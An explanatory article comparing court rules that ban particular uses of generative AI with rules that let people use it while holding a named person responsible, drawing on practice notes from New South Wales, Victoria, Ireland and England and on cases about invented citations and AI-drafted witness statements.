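# Banning Uses of Generative AI or Holding Users Responsible: Two Ways to Write the Rules

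## What a ban on a use and a responsibility rule are

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to a request, using patterns from a large body of training material. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. Since 2023, courts, professional regulators and legislatures in many countries have written rules about its use in work that other people depend on. Most of these rules follow one of two designs or combine them. A ban on a use forbids people from using AI for a named task, such as drafting a witness statement or giving therapy, whether or not the result is good. A responsibility rule allows the use but holds a named person responsible for the result.

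Both designs respond largely to hallucinations, which are false content that generative AI sometimes presents as fact. In law, the typical hallucination is a citation (a reference to an earlier judgment that supports an argument) to a judgment that no court gave. The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024) describes hallucinations as "apparently plausible, authoritative and coherent" responses that are wrong or invented. A practice note is a court's instructions to parties on how to conduct cases. Some courts call it a practice direction, and a single judge may issue such instructions as a standing order.

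The word "AI" covers much more than generative AI, so a rule that uses it loosely can cause problems. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) notes that the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to rank search results for decades. A lawyer ordered to disclose "any use of AI" may therefore need to disclose an ordinary database search and not realize it.

### Five points of difference

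A ban on a use prohibits an act, such as having a chatbot write a certain kind of document. A lawyer who does this breaks the rule even if the document is flawless. A responsibility rule regulates the result, so the lawyer may use any tool, or none, but is responsible for what reaches the court. Some responsibility rules do not mention AI. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, for example, lawyers certify that the claims they put to a court rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. A rule like this, which applies to conduct or results without naming AI, is technology-neutral.

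A court can also enforce a ban earlier, before a false citation has misled anyone, whereas it usually enforces a responsibility rule after a judge or an opponent has found an error. Many responsibility rules also contain a verification duty, which requires users to check content against a reliable source before relying on it. UNC Law Library describes an order of the Gray County Court in Texas that requires a human with a Texas law licence to check AI-generated information against a traditional, non-AI source. A lawyer who skips that check has broken the duty even if every citation is sound, though nobody is likely to ask about the check until a citation proves false.

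A ban can apply to everyone who might perform the task, whether a lawyer, a witness, an outside expert or a self-represented litigant, while a responsibility rule needs a particular person to hold to account. The Supreme Court of Queensland made this explicit in September 2025. Its practice direction requires submissions to identify the person responsible for them and lawyers to verify the citations, according to the website Eperoto's worldwide list of court rules. Such a rule is most effective against people who could lose a professional licence, which self-represented litigants do not have.

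The two kinds of rule differ most in what must be proved. Enforcing a ban requires proving how a document was produced, which often cannot be reliably determined from the finished text. Under a responsibility rule, the evidence is often in the document itself, since anyone with access to the law reports can check whether a cited case exists. Subtler errors, such as misreading a real judgment, take more work to prove. If the rule punishes only carelessness, the court must also decide how much checking would have been enough.

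The penalties for breaching a ban and a responsibility rule overlap a good deal. In New South Wales, lawyers who use AI in evidence against the rules risk a finding of contempt of court, and the court will throw the material out, according to Neilson's *‘Not a substitute’* (2024). Queensland's courts may refuse to admit a document or may order one side to pay the other's legal costs. In Tasmania, lawyers who breach the Supreme Court's guidelines may have to pay such costs personally and may face the state's Legal Profession Board, according to Carolino's *Tasmania Supreme Court releases guidelines for generative AI use* (2026). A ban penalises the use itself, so a careful user can lose accurate evidence, whereas a responsibility rule does not penalise a careful user whose work is accurate.

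### Forms between the two

The rule closest to a ban allows a use only with leave, which is the court's advance permission to do something its rules otherwise forbid. The applicant typically has to say which program they will use, what they will use it for, and what benefit they expect. The judge can then weigh the individual case before any harm occurs, but each use requires an extra application.

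A declaration of AI use is a statement that the author did or did not use AI, sometimes with the tool and the passages named. The author remains free to use AI, and the reader learns where to be wary. Courts disagree about whether to require one. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff* lists Canada's Federal Court and the superior courts of Manitoba and Yukon among those that do. Courts in Alberta and Quebec only urge caution. In New Zealand and Singapore, people need to disclose AI use only if the court asks, and the Illinois Supreme Court's policy is that courts should not require disclosure. The practice is still spreading in places. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports that a UK judge told expert witnesses in November 2026 to be open about their use of AI.

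A certification of accuracy is a signed statement that someone has checked the content, whatever tool produced it. It is close to a plain responsibility rule, and critics have called it redundant, because the signer already answers for the content. In November 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed that lawyers certify either that they had used no AI or that a human had reviewed all the AI-generated text for accuracy. Many lawyers replied that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, and the court dropped the idea in June 2024, according to UNC Law Library. A certificate does duplicate that duty, but it also reminds lawyers of it when they file and makes a false signature a wrong in its own right. A certification rule can also include duties that help with proof. Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in California, requires the lead trial lawyer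 to certify that they have verified any AI-generated content, and tells lawyers to keep their prompts, the requests they typed into the system.

### One lawyer, two documents

An invented example shows how these forms work. A lawyer named Reed represents a homeowner who is suing a roofer over water damage. Reed asks a chatbot to write the brief, the written argument that sets out the law for the judge. The draft cites eight earlier cases, one of which does not exist. Reed also pastes in notes of a conversation with a neighbour and asks for a witness statement. The neighbour had said, "I think the cover was off the roof by Tuesday, but I'm not certain." The chatbot writes that the cover "was off the roof by Tuesday". The neighbour reads the statement quickly and signs it.

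If both uses are banned, Reed has broken the rule twice, and would have done so even if all eight cases were real and the statement had kept the neighbour's doubt. If the court requires permission, Reed must apply before using the chatbot, and the judge might allow it for the brief but not for the statement. If the rule requires only a declaration, Reed can comply by disclosing the chatbot's use without changing either document. The invented case then stays in the brief unless the disclosure prompts someone to look for it.

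Under a certification rule, Reed must either check the eight cases or sign something false. The rule protects the witness statement less, because Reed could honestly certify that the neighbour had read and approved every word. A plain responsibility rule has the same weakness. Reed will be held responsible for the invented case once the other side looks it up, but no published source records what the neighbour remembered, so nobody may ever discover that the neighbour's doubt was left out. A mixed rule bans AI only for the witness statement.

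| Kind of rule | Chatbot drafts the brief | Chatbot drafts the witness statement | What someone must sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on both uses | Forbidden | Forbidden | Nothing, or a declaration of non-use |
| Use only with leave | Allowed if the court agrees first | Allowed if the court agrees first | An application for leave |
| Declaration of AI use | Allowed | Allowed | A statement that Reed used AI, perhaps naming the tool and passages |
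| Certification of accuracy | Allowed | Allowed | A statement that someone has checked the content |
| Responsibility rule | Allowed | Allowed | Only the usual signatures |
| Mixed rule | Allowed, with a verification duty | Forbidden | Verification of the citations; a declaration of non-use for the statement |

### Rules and standards

Law and economics, the study of legal rules through their costs and incentives, offers two ideas that help in choosing among these forms. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes laws by when they get their content. A rule in Kaplow's sense, such as "do not use generative AI to draft a witness statement", has its content fixed before people act. A standard, such as "take reasonable care that what you file is accurate", gets its content afterwards, when a judge or tribunal applies it to what someone did.

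Rules usually take more work to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the answer in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because each person must guess how a tribunal will judge the conduct, and the tribunal must then work out the answer itself. Which takes less work overall therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose that a court spends 200 extra hours settling a precise rule, and that the rule saves half an hour of legal work on each filing. The court's extra time is recovered after 400 filings, which a busy court may receive in days. For a question that arises five times a year, a standard takes less work. It may also take less work where the technology changes quickly, since the court must redraft a rule whenever it goes out of date.

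Kaplow adds that when people can easily find out what a rule means for them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content they will learn only later. Precision is a separate matter, because a legal command can be more or less detailed whether its content is set before or after the act (Kaplow, 2012, *General Characteristics of Rules*). A crude rule can still forbid harmless uses and miss harmful ones.

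A ban on a use is nearly always a rule in this sense, although a phrase such as "except in exceptional cases" adds a standard to it. A responsibility rule can be either. "Act as a competent lawyer would" is a standard, while "confirm that every case you cite exists" is a rule, and a lawyer can follow it without guessing what it requires. Responsibility rules can therefore have some of the advantages of clarity too.

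### Regulation before harm and liability after it

The other idea is about whether to control conduct in advance or make people pay for the harm they cause. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that the choice depends on.

- Knowledge of the risk. If the people who carry on an activity understand its dangers better than an official does, liability lets them use what they know. If the official knows more, regulation has the advantage.
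- Ability to pay. A person who could never pay for the full harm has too little reason to prevent it, which favours regulation.
- The chance of escaping suit. Where victims cannot trace the harm, or do not notice it, the threat of liability is weak, and this also favours regulation.
- Administrative cost. Liability costs money only when harm has occurred, while regulators must supervise the careful as well as the careless. This usually favours liability, but some regulations are very cheap to enforce.

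*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), a companion paper, formalises the first three conditions. A party spends an amount x on care, and more care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that does harm h. Society does best when each party minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But under liability, the party faces a suit only with probability q and can pay no more than its assets y. It therefore minimises x + p(x) · q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If q is below 1 or y is below h, the party takes too little care.

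Suppose an hour of checking costs Reed $200 and cuts the chance of a false case in the brief from 10% to 1%, and a false case costs other people $10,000 in wasted work. The check prevents $900 of expected harm, so a lawyer who was certain to pay for any harm would do it. If opponents caught only one false case in five, Reed's expected saving would drop to $180, less than the check costs. The expected saving would also be $180 for a self-represented litigant whose time is worth as much as Reed's but who has only $2,000 to lose, even if opponents caught every false case.

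Regulation has a different flaw in the model. The regulator cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets a single standard to suit the average. Low-risk parties then take more care than they need to, and high-risk parties take too little. Regulation works better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when the parties are similar. It can also help when people underestimate a danger that the regulator understands. A litigant who does not know that chatbots invent cases will not check for invented cases, however heavy the penalty.

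The four conditions fit AI rules only loosely. Shavell's regulator sets a level of care, whereas a ban on a use removes the activity and its benefits along with the risk. A professional who files false citations can also lose a career as well as money, so a lawyer has more at stake than assets. The conditions still distinguish Reed's two documents fairly well, because an opponent can trace an invented case in minutes but may never trace a change in a witness's memory.

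Shavell also found that using both methods together is often best. The regulator can set a lower minimum than it would need without liability, because the threat of liability pushes the riskier parties to do more than the minimum. Combining the methods has no advantage when people will almost never have to pay, because liability then adds nothing to regulation, or when they will always pay in full, because regulation is then unnecessary.

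Most real regimes are mixed in roughly this way. A September 2025 practice direction from Jamaica's Supreme Court, summarised by Eperoto, bans AI for affidavits (sworn written evidence), witness statements and expert reports. It lets lawyers and parties use AI for other documents if they verify the text and file a declaration, and it sets sanctions for non-compliance. The Turks and Caicos Islands and New South Wales also ban AI for witness statements and allow it, with conditions, for legal argument. The High Court of Kerala, in India, has similar rules for judges. It forbids the use of AI to reach findings or write judgments in the state's district courts, but permits it as an aid if a human verifies the output. The Supreme Court of Victoria is closer to a pure responsibility rule. Its practice note allows people to use AI and provides for possible sanctions against lawyers who cite AI output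 without verifying it, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Victoria Supreme Court issues practice note and judicial guidelines on AI use*.

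## The case for banning particular uses

Supporters of bans make five claims: some uses are harmful in themselves, some leave no time or means to check the output, some harm is irreversible, certain decisions must be made by a person, and a clear line is easy to learn and follow. The last claim is a reason to write any rule precisely, whatever the rule requires. The other four are reasons to expect that a responsibility rule would fail for a particular task, and most bans depend on only one or two of them.

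### The New South Wales practice note

An Australian practice note, the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* (2025), applies much of this argument. The note, usually called SC Gen 23, took effect in its current form on 3 February 2025. The District Court of New South Wales adopted it together with any future amendments, and five other courts and tribunals in the state have adopted it, according to UNSW's *GenAI use in litigation* (2026). The Supreme Court was reviewing the note in March 2026, and the Law Society of NSW's *Court Protocols on AI* (2026) still listed it on 14 May.

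The note defines generative AI fairly narrowly. It excludes tools that only correct spelling or grammar, transcribe, translate or format. It also excludes search engines that return a list of websites, and legal research software that searches legislation, judgments and legal books, so the rules do not cover an ordinary Westlaw search.

The strictest clauses ban using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements, character references or other material meant to reflect a witness's evidence or opinion. The ban also covers anything else that a party tenders in evidence or uses in cross-examination. AI may not be used to alter, embellish, strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's written evidence either. The note permits work that is "merely preparatory" to drafting. Reed, the lawyer in the invented example, could probably have a chatbot sort the notes of the neighbour's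 conversation by topic, but could not have it turn them into sentences for the neighbour to sign.

Each affidavit, witness statement and character reference must also state that generative AI was not used to generate its content. Under the note, the court can grant leave to use it in "exceptional cases", but only for documents attached to the statement (annexures and exhibits), not for the witness's own account.

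The rule for expert reports is softer. An expert needs the court's permission before using generative AI to draft or prepare any part of a report, and the application must list the documents the expert proposes to submit to the program. An expert who gets permission must say which parts of the report drew on AI, name the program and version, and attach a record of the prompts and settings unless the court waives the record. The note gives plausible examples of such work, including analysing sound, video and very large data sets. In professional negligence cases and some work injury cases, where parties obtain expert reports before the court first deals with the matter, they must instead ask at the first directions hearing for permission to rely on a report that drew on AI.

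A separate clause protects material that people handed over under compulsion, such as documents produced on subpoena (a court's order to produce them), and material that a court has suppressed. Nobody may enter this material into a generative AI program unless the lawyer or other person running the case is satisfied that it will stay in a controlled environment under confidentiality restrictions, be used only for that case, and not be used to train the program. The clause appears under the heading "General prohibition", but it leaves the decision to the person running the case, so it works partly as a responsibility rule.

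The note then permits people to use AI to produce chronologies, indexes and witness lists, to summarise or review documents and transcripts, and to prepare briefs (in Australia, the papers that instruct a barrister) or drafts of the prosecution's case statement. They may also use it to write submissions, which are the parties' legal arguments, but the author must then verify, in the submissions themselves, that every legal reference and every reference to the evidence exists, is accurate and is relevant. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) added the word "solely" to make clear that an AI tool may help with this check but may not do all of it.

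The clause on submissions is a responsibility rule inside a restrictive regime. A lawyer can have a chatbot draft the argument without permission, and the lawyer's professional duties do not change. Only people who used AI must include the verification, so including it also declares that they used AI. The court has therefore treated a witness's account as a special kind of text, rather than treating AI drafting as wrong in general.

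### Harm in the use itself

Witness statements are treated as special because their value depends on whose words they are. A judge wants to know what the witness remembers and how surely, and the witness's choice of words is part of the evidence. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from a body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, contrasts legal argument with witness statements and expert reports, which "are, or ought to be, the words of someone other than the legal representative". If a chatbot chose the words, checking them for accuracy later cannot make them the witness's own.

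The check may also be unreliable, because witnesses often have only their memory to compare the draft with, and reading the draft can change that memory. The English Court of Appeal's *R v FGD* (2026) repeats a warning from a 2005 judgment that an honest witness may change the emphasis of their evidence to fit what seems a better recollection of events. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026) applies the point to lawyers who tidy a statement with a chatbot, and cites research by Samantha Chan and colleagues, who found that conversational AI amplifies false memories in witness interviews. If Reed's neighbour reads that the cover "was off the roof by Tuesday" and becomes certain of it, the neighbour will sincerely say yes when Reed asks whether the statement is accurate.

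The Civil Justice Council heard similar worries in its consultation, including that AI tools may "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence" (Local Government Lawyer, *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*). In October 2026 it recommended that witnesses of fact in civil cases declare that no AI tool generated or influenced the substance of their statements (Bot Mutiny, *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales*, 2026). It considered lawyers' existing duties sufficient for legal argument, which is nearly the same approach as New South Wales took.

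A case that the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026 is a good test of the claim. Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe how an English police officer prepared a victim personal statement, which tells the court how a crime affected the victim. The officer uploaded a transcript of the victim's interview to Microsoft Copilot and asked for the most impactful statement possible, one that would put the offence in a higher category for sentencing. In a further prompt, the officer quoted the sentencing guideline and asked for something that would "make a judge or reader weep". The offender, Jerome Gibson, was sentenced to 44 months in prison and later challenged the sentence, partly because of the statement.

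The statement drew on what the victim had said. The sentencing judge had recognised it as rhetoric and relied only on a few facts the victim had recounted, such as Gibson's balaclava and her fear that he meant to kill her. The appeal judges therefore found that the statement had not lengthened the sentence, and this ground of appeal failed. They still called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and held that nobody should ever rely on a statement prepared this way in a criminal case. This supports the argument for a ban, because the statement could have passed a check of its facts against the transcript and still been worthless as evidence of how the victim herself would describe the crime.

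But the officer asked for a distorted statement, and a human ghostwriter following the same instructions would have done the same wrong. Dolan and Hill argue that the court condemned the corruption of the evidence, and that AI was only the means. They point out that police officers properly write statements from what witnesses tell them, and that lawyers commonly help with drafting. Lawyers can also spoil a statement without any AI. In a 2013 case about the pub company JD Wetherspoon, an English judge criticised statements that were really legal argument and said that the court should strike out the offending parts. The Gibson case is therefore little evidence about a careful officer who asks Copilot for a plain and faithful statement.

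The hardest objection to this part of the argument is that a lawyer may turn a rambling conversation into tidy paragraphs, so a program should be allowed to do the same. One answer is that the lawyer heard the witness, has professional duties about the statement, and can explain later where a phrase came from. This answer is weaker when a chatbot works from a full transcript and a lawyer supervises it. The New South Wales note's exemption for translation software is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because translation replaces every word the witness used.

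*R v FGD* supports a second objection, that courts can sometimes repair the damage. In that rape trial, the complainant was the only prosecution witness. A download of the complainant's phone revealed a summary of their account and 24 likely cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. The trial judge halted the case, ruling that a fair trial had become impossible, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June 2026. The complainant's main evidence was an interview the police had apparently recorded years before, so the AI could have affected only the answers in cross-examination. The jury could also read everything the AI had suggested, whereas human coaching usually happens in private and leaves no full record.

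The judges still held that coaching a witness by any means is forbidden, and wanted witnesses firmly discouraged from preparing with AI. But their reasoning suggests that, instead of a ban, rules could require people to keep the first account and the AI's output. Proctor gives lawyers similar advice about first drafts. The weakness is that someone has to know AI was involved before asking for the record. In *FGD*, the use of AI emerged only because the trial judge had ordered a download of the whole phone after a dispute over other material. The argument for a ban is strongest for the many civil witness statements that have no recorded interview behind them, and weaker where a reliable record of the witness's own words exists.

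Police forces in England and Wales are now under a restriction of this kind, at least temporarily. *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they were told to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements.

### No time or means to check

A duty to verify an AI's answers depends on having time to check them before someone relies on them. At a November 2026 hearing in East St. Louis, Illinois, there was almost none. Tom Applewhite was representing the plaintiff in a workplace disability case before Nancy Rosenstengel, a federal judge. Each time she asked a question, Applewhite typed on his phone, waited, and then largely read the answer from the screen, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Lawyer Caught Reading AI Answers Off His Phone*. At first he said he was writing notes into a system that "pulls up my record for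 me". When the judge asked whether he was using AI, he readily said yes. She told him to argue the case himself, but he kept using it.

In an order of 30 November, Rosenstengel wrote that she saw no sign that Applewhite had paused to assess whether the answers were accurate or the arguments helped his client. She did not sanction him, but she changed her guidelines to bar lawyers and self-represented litigants from using AI when presenting an argument or during trial, a rule that she "previously thought went without saying" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US judge bars use of AI in her courtroom*, 2026). Applewhite told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly (Davis, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, 2026).

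Her reasoning fits the claim well. A lawyer who reads out an answer seconds after it appears has no time to look up the cases it cites, and the judge may act on it before anyone has checked them. The judge also asks questions partly to learn how the lawyer would defend a weak point, which a chatbot's answer does not show. Confidentiality does not seem to have been the problem, since EconoTimes' *Illinois Judge Bars Lawyers From Using AI While Presenting Arguments* (2026) describes the system as offline.

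The rule forbids more than this reasoning supports, however. Rosenstengel distinguished between a lawyer who uses AI "merely to expedite his search through the record" and one who depends on it to address the court, but her rule forbids both. Lawyers who speak from memory also make unchecked statements. A program that finds the transcript page where a witness mentioned a date might make a lawyer's answer more accurate, and the lawyer could check the page on the spot. A judge can also allow time for checking by calling a short break or accepting a written answer the next day.

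Applewhite's persistence is evidence for both sides. It suggests that general professional duties did not restrain him. But the judge had told him to argue the case himself, which was in effect a ban that applied only to him, and he ignored that instruction in front of her.

Courts can also deal with live prompting under older rules. In a 2026 English High Court case, a witness was coached during cross-examination through smart glasses connected to his phone, according to Bristows' *Witness Coaching 2.0* (2026). The court rejected all of his evidence, including his earlier written statement. The existing rule against coaching witnesses covers a chatbot as readily as a person whispering through an earpiece. A ban on AI may still be a useful warning, particularly to witnesses and litigants who have never heard of the older rule.

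### Harm that nobody can undo

Penalising a user after a leak does not make the document secret again, whereas a judge can disregard a false citation. SC Gen 23 warns that a program may store prompts and draw on them when it responds to other users, unless someone has disabled that feature. It also warns that public chatbots lack adequate safeguards for confidentiality and for legal professional privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. People whose information has leaked may never learn how it happened. They are therefore unlikely to sue, which in Shavell's model favours regulation before the harm occurs.

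The court in *R v FGD* raised a related danger for complainants in sexual cases. Using AI may make their personal information public in a way they never anticipated. It may also give the defence new lines of inquiry, and so lead to a more intrusive search of their online activity. A later apology from the software company, or a costs order against a lawyer, would do little to help them.

This is a weak argument for banning a task, because the risk comes from the tool and its settings. A chatbot on a public website and a program running inside a law firm's own systems may write the same summary of subpoenaed documents but carry very different risks of disclosure. The New South Wales court accepted this when it added the exception for controlled environments. Its original text of November 2024 had no such exception, and an article on Mondaq (2024) complained that the text seemed to rule out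 AI document review entirely. Irreversible harm therefore justifies a ban on putting certain material into certain tools.

Even the narrower ban relies on lawyers to satisfy themselves about the supplier's arrangements, and few lawyers can test whether a company really keeps their data out of training. If a lawyer is wrong, the disclosure is just as permanent as it would be with no rule. Courts could reduce this risk by approving particular programs themselves, as the Supreme Court of Victoria already does for its own judges and staff.

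### Decisions that a person must make

A litigant who brings a dispute to court is entitled to have a judge consider it. On this view, a machine-written judgment would be defective even if it reached the right result, because nobody with the authority to decide would have weighed the case. As in the argument about witness statements, an accurate text is not enough, because the reader needs to know that a particular person's mind produced it. Laws that forbid AI therapy rest partly on a similar idea about human judgment.

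Victoria's rules for judges follow this reasoning closely. They forbid using generative AI for judicial decision-making, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*. Judges and court staff may use court-approved tools to organise and find case materials, produce summaries and chronologies, help with legal research and proofread, but not as a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence and arguments. The High Court of Kerala's rules for district judges make a similar distinction between deciding and assisting. Victoria has a fairly strict ban for its judges, but it holds the people who appear before them responsible for how they use AI.

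The ban on machine decisions is hard to apply in practice because deciding and assisting overlap. A summary of a 900-page transcript leaves out nearly everything, so a judge who relies on it has let the program select which facts to consider. A chronology or a list of relevant cases has the same effect to a lesser extent. The ban therefore works only if judges check the evidence themselves, and nobody outside the judge's office can observe whether they do. An appeal court sees the written reasons, which may look sound whether or not the judge read the evidence.

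Another objection is that the law can hold officials responsible for AI-assisted decisions without forbidding them. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes a US case about government grants that officials terminated based on ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had been told to answer "Yes" or "No" with a brief explanation in under 120 characters. The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. The court compared this to a comedian's line that the devil made her do it, and ruled against the government. That result required no ban on AI. But the ruling came only after the grants had ended and someone had sued, so holding officials responsible provided a remedy without preventing the decisions.

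That remedy is harder to apply to judges. Someone who loses a case can appeal but generally cannot sue the judge, and an appeal claiming that the judge did not really think about the case would need evidence that litigants rarely have. The argument for a ban is therefore stronger for judges than for officials whose decisions a court can review in full.

Supporters of the principle that "a person must decide" have not settled how far it extends beyond judges, and the phrase gives little guidance on whether it covers a charging decision or a parking fine. Detectives are one unclear case. In October 2026 the body that investigates police misconduct in England and Wales was looking into a senior Derbyshire officer's alleged use of Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases, according to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026). The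 officer is accused of gross misconduct, which is an offence under general rules of police discipline.

### A line that people can learn

A lawyer can explain Rosenstengel's rule to a trainee in one sentence, while "take reasonable care with AI" needs a much longer explanation, and the trainee may still get it wrong. LSJ's *Generative AI use*, an article for lawyers in New South Wales, describes SC Gen 23 as setting clear obligations, including prohibitions. Kaplow's argument about why people follow rules also supports banning particular uses.

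Judges may also benefit from clear limits on using AI. Neilson (2026), in *‘Lack of uniformity’*, reports that in August 2026 a judge of Australia's Federal Court spoke of a "lack of uniformity" in what members of courts and tribunals understand about AI, including how and when to use it. If each judge has to work out the limits alone, two litigants in the same courthouse may be treated differently.

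Some uses are harder to classify. Under SC Gen 23, a program may correct a witness's grammar but may not rephrase the witness's evidence, and a single click in a word processor can do both. A search engine that lists websites is exempt, but one that produces an apparently personalised answer is not, and Google now often does both on the same page. The Civil Justice Council expects it will soon be difficult to tell when and how people have used AI, because ordinary legal software increasingly contains it. It gave this as a reason not to require declarations for statements of case, the documents that set out each side's claims. The problem is at least as serious for a ban, because the penalty depends on whether a use counts as banned.

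The rules also differ between courts, so a lawyer who works in several must learn them all, even if each is simple. A precise responsibility rule, such as a duty to confirm that every cited case exists, is just as easy to teach and does not require anyone to decide what counts as AI. Clarity is therefore a reason for a ban only if another argument has shown that the use should stop.

### Bans on all AI drafting

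A few US judges have gone much further than New South Wales. *Standing Orders* (Brown, Walters and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michael Newman, a federal judge in southern Ohio, banned all use of AI but made an exception for information from legal search engines. People who broke the order risked financial penalties, a finding of contempt, the removal of their documents from the case or the dismissal of the lawsuit. Brown and colleagues found that such complete bans were rare in February 2024. They also noted that legal search engines had begun to use AI to write case summaries and produce search results, which makes an exception for them hard to interpret.

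The arguments for narrower bans do not support a total ban. A brief is a lawyer's argument, and its value does not depend on whether the lawyer chose each word. The lawyer usually has days to check it and access to the law reports. Lawyers may well put confidential facts into the prompt, but a rule about tools would deal with that. The judge still makes the decision. One could argue that a lawyer's professional judgment also has to be personal, and Rosenstengel did object that Applewhite had "offloaded core legal tasks to AI". But a lawyer who revises and checks a draft at a desk has exercised judgment in a way that Applewhite, reading from a phone, apparently had not. A total ban is admittedly very simple, except that it requires deciding what counts as AI.

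The argument that users lack the means to check AI output is stronger for people without lawyers. In early 2024 the federal court for eastern Missouri banned generative AI for self-represented litigants only, according to Brown and colleagues. English guidance for judges, which the Civil Justice Council quotes, says that such litigants rarely have the skills to verify a chatbot's legal information, and that a chatbot may be the only help some of them receive. A ban would then protect the court from bad citations but could take away some litigants' only source of advice. For that reason the Council considers it undesirable to discourage litigants from using AI, and it has not yet settled on a rule for them.

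A better argument for total bans is the volume of text that AI produces. In September 2026 three judges in Florida warned of a "flood of filings that are difficult to navigate", as Wilkins reports. Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society in England and Wales, complained that three pages from a lawyer become "a rambling 60 pages from a commercial AI", according to Bot Mutiny. Dolan and Hill describe submissions that repeat one proposition in several forms and cite real but irrelevant cases. A duty to check that citations exist does not solve this problem, because every citation in a 60-page document may be real. But a court can set a page limit, which applies equally to long-winded lawyers and still lets people use AI to help write a short brief.

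## The case for allowing use and holding people responsible

Supporters of responsibility rules want courts to require accurate documents but let people write them in any way, just as a page limit restricts a document's length but not how it is written. They reason that a false citation does the same damage whether it came from a chatbot, a tired trainee or a careless search, and that lawyers already have a duty not to file one. The person who signs the document is in the best position to check it. A rule about AI use will also become hard to apply as AI spreads through word processors and search engines. Under a responsibility rule, the court considers what the signer did, so it can punish a liar more heavily than someone who made an honest mistake.

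In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court applied much of this reasoning to two cases. In the first, Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, drafted a claim for Frederick Ayinde, who wanted Haringey council to house him temporarily. Haringey Law Centre, the charity running the case, had instructed her. The claim cited five cases that do not exist. In the second, Hamad Al-Haroun was suing a Qatari bank for £89.4 million. His solicitor, Abid Hussain, filed a witness statement that relied on legal research Al-Haroun had done himself, partly with AI tools. The court's staff found 45 citations in the material from Al-Haroun and Hussain, 18 of them to cases that did not exist.

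### Duties that lawyers already have

English lawyers must not mislead a court or put forward arguments that are not properly arguable. The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must therefore check the results before relying on them, just as they must take responsibility for a trainee's research or material they found on the internet. In the United States, Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024, also applies existing duties to generative AI, including competence, confidentiality, honesty towards courts, supervision and reasonable fees. The opinion interprets the association's model rules, so state regulators do not have to follow it.

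In February 2026 the Civil Justice Council proposed to leave most court documents in England and Wales to these duties. It saw no need for a new rule on statements of case or skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's legal argument), provided that each document names the lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, by Weightmans, a law firm that responded to the consultation, reports a "strong consensus" for this view. Lawyers have an interest in avoiding extra paperwork, so their agreement is only modest evidence. They also did not all agree. According to New Law Journal, Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, wanted "new rules on transparency" alongside training and good management of AI systems.

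These duties already applied to Forey and Hussain and did not stop them. Professional bodies had also warned lawyers about invented cases in 2023 and early 2024. The High Court concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient". It told heads of chambers (groups of barristers who share premises and staff) and managing partners of law firms to take practical measures, and said that judges would ask about them at future hearings on lawyers' conduct. This does not show that a ban would have worked better. Forey denied using AI at all, and a lawyer who cites five cases without looking them up may also fail to check the court's rules on AI.

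General duties are a poorer guide for people who are not lawyers. In *Guerin v O'Doherty*, which the Irish Court of Appeal decided in March 2026, the defendant relied on AI-generated material that cited non-existent authorities. According to Zeno.FM's *Generative AI in litigation* (2026), the court did not hold this against her, because litigants had no guidance on using AI when she filed. *Practice Direction HC142* (2026), by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, instead lists the material among the court's reasons for refusing to strike out the claim against her. If Zeno.FM's account is right, the court thought it unfair to enforce a duty that nobody had explained to her. Ireland's High Court and Court of Appeal have since issued practice directions that explain the duty.

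### What the signer has to check

High Court judges named several sources lawyers can use to check AI research: the government's legislation database, the National Archives' judgments database, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. The first two are free. Forey's lawyers suggested that her chambers lacked textbooks and subscriptions, but the judges gave this little weight because she could have searched the National Archives or visited her Inn of Court's library.

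Checking that a citation leads to a real case is only the first step. One of Forey's invented cases carried the reference number of a real judgment about a charity's business rates. Many of the real cases Al-Haroun cited did not contain the words he quoted or support the point he made. Forey also wrote that a housing statute "requires" councils to provide temporary accommodation during a review, when it says that they "may". A careful signer therefore has to open each source, find the passage, compare it with the draft and check that the law is still current.

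Ireland's High Court practice direction, HC 142, requires much the same. It took effect on 1 September 2026 and covers civil proceedings. People who use generative AI must verify that the content is current, complete, accurate and relevant, and that every authority exists and supports the point made. They cannot rely on any AI tool to confirm this, although they may read an original judgment stored in an AI product. This is stricter than the New South Wales note, which lets AI help with the check.

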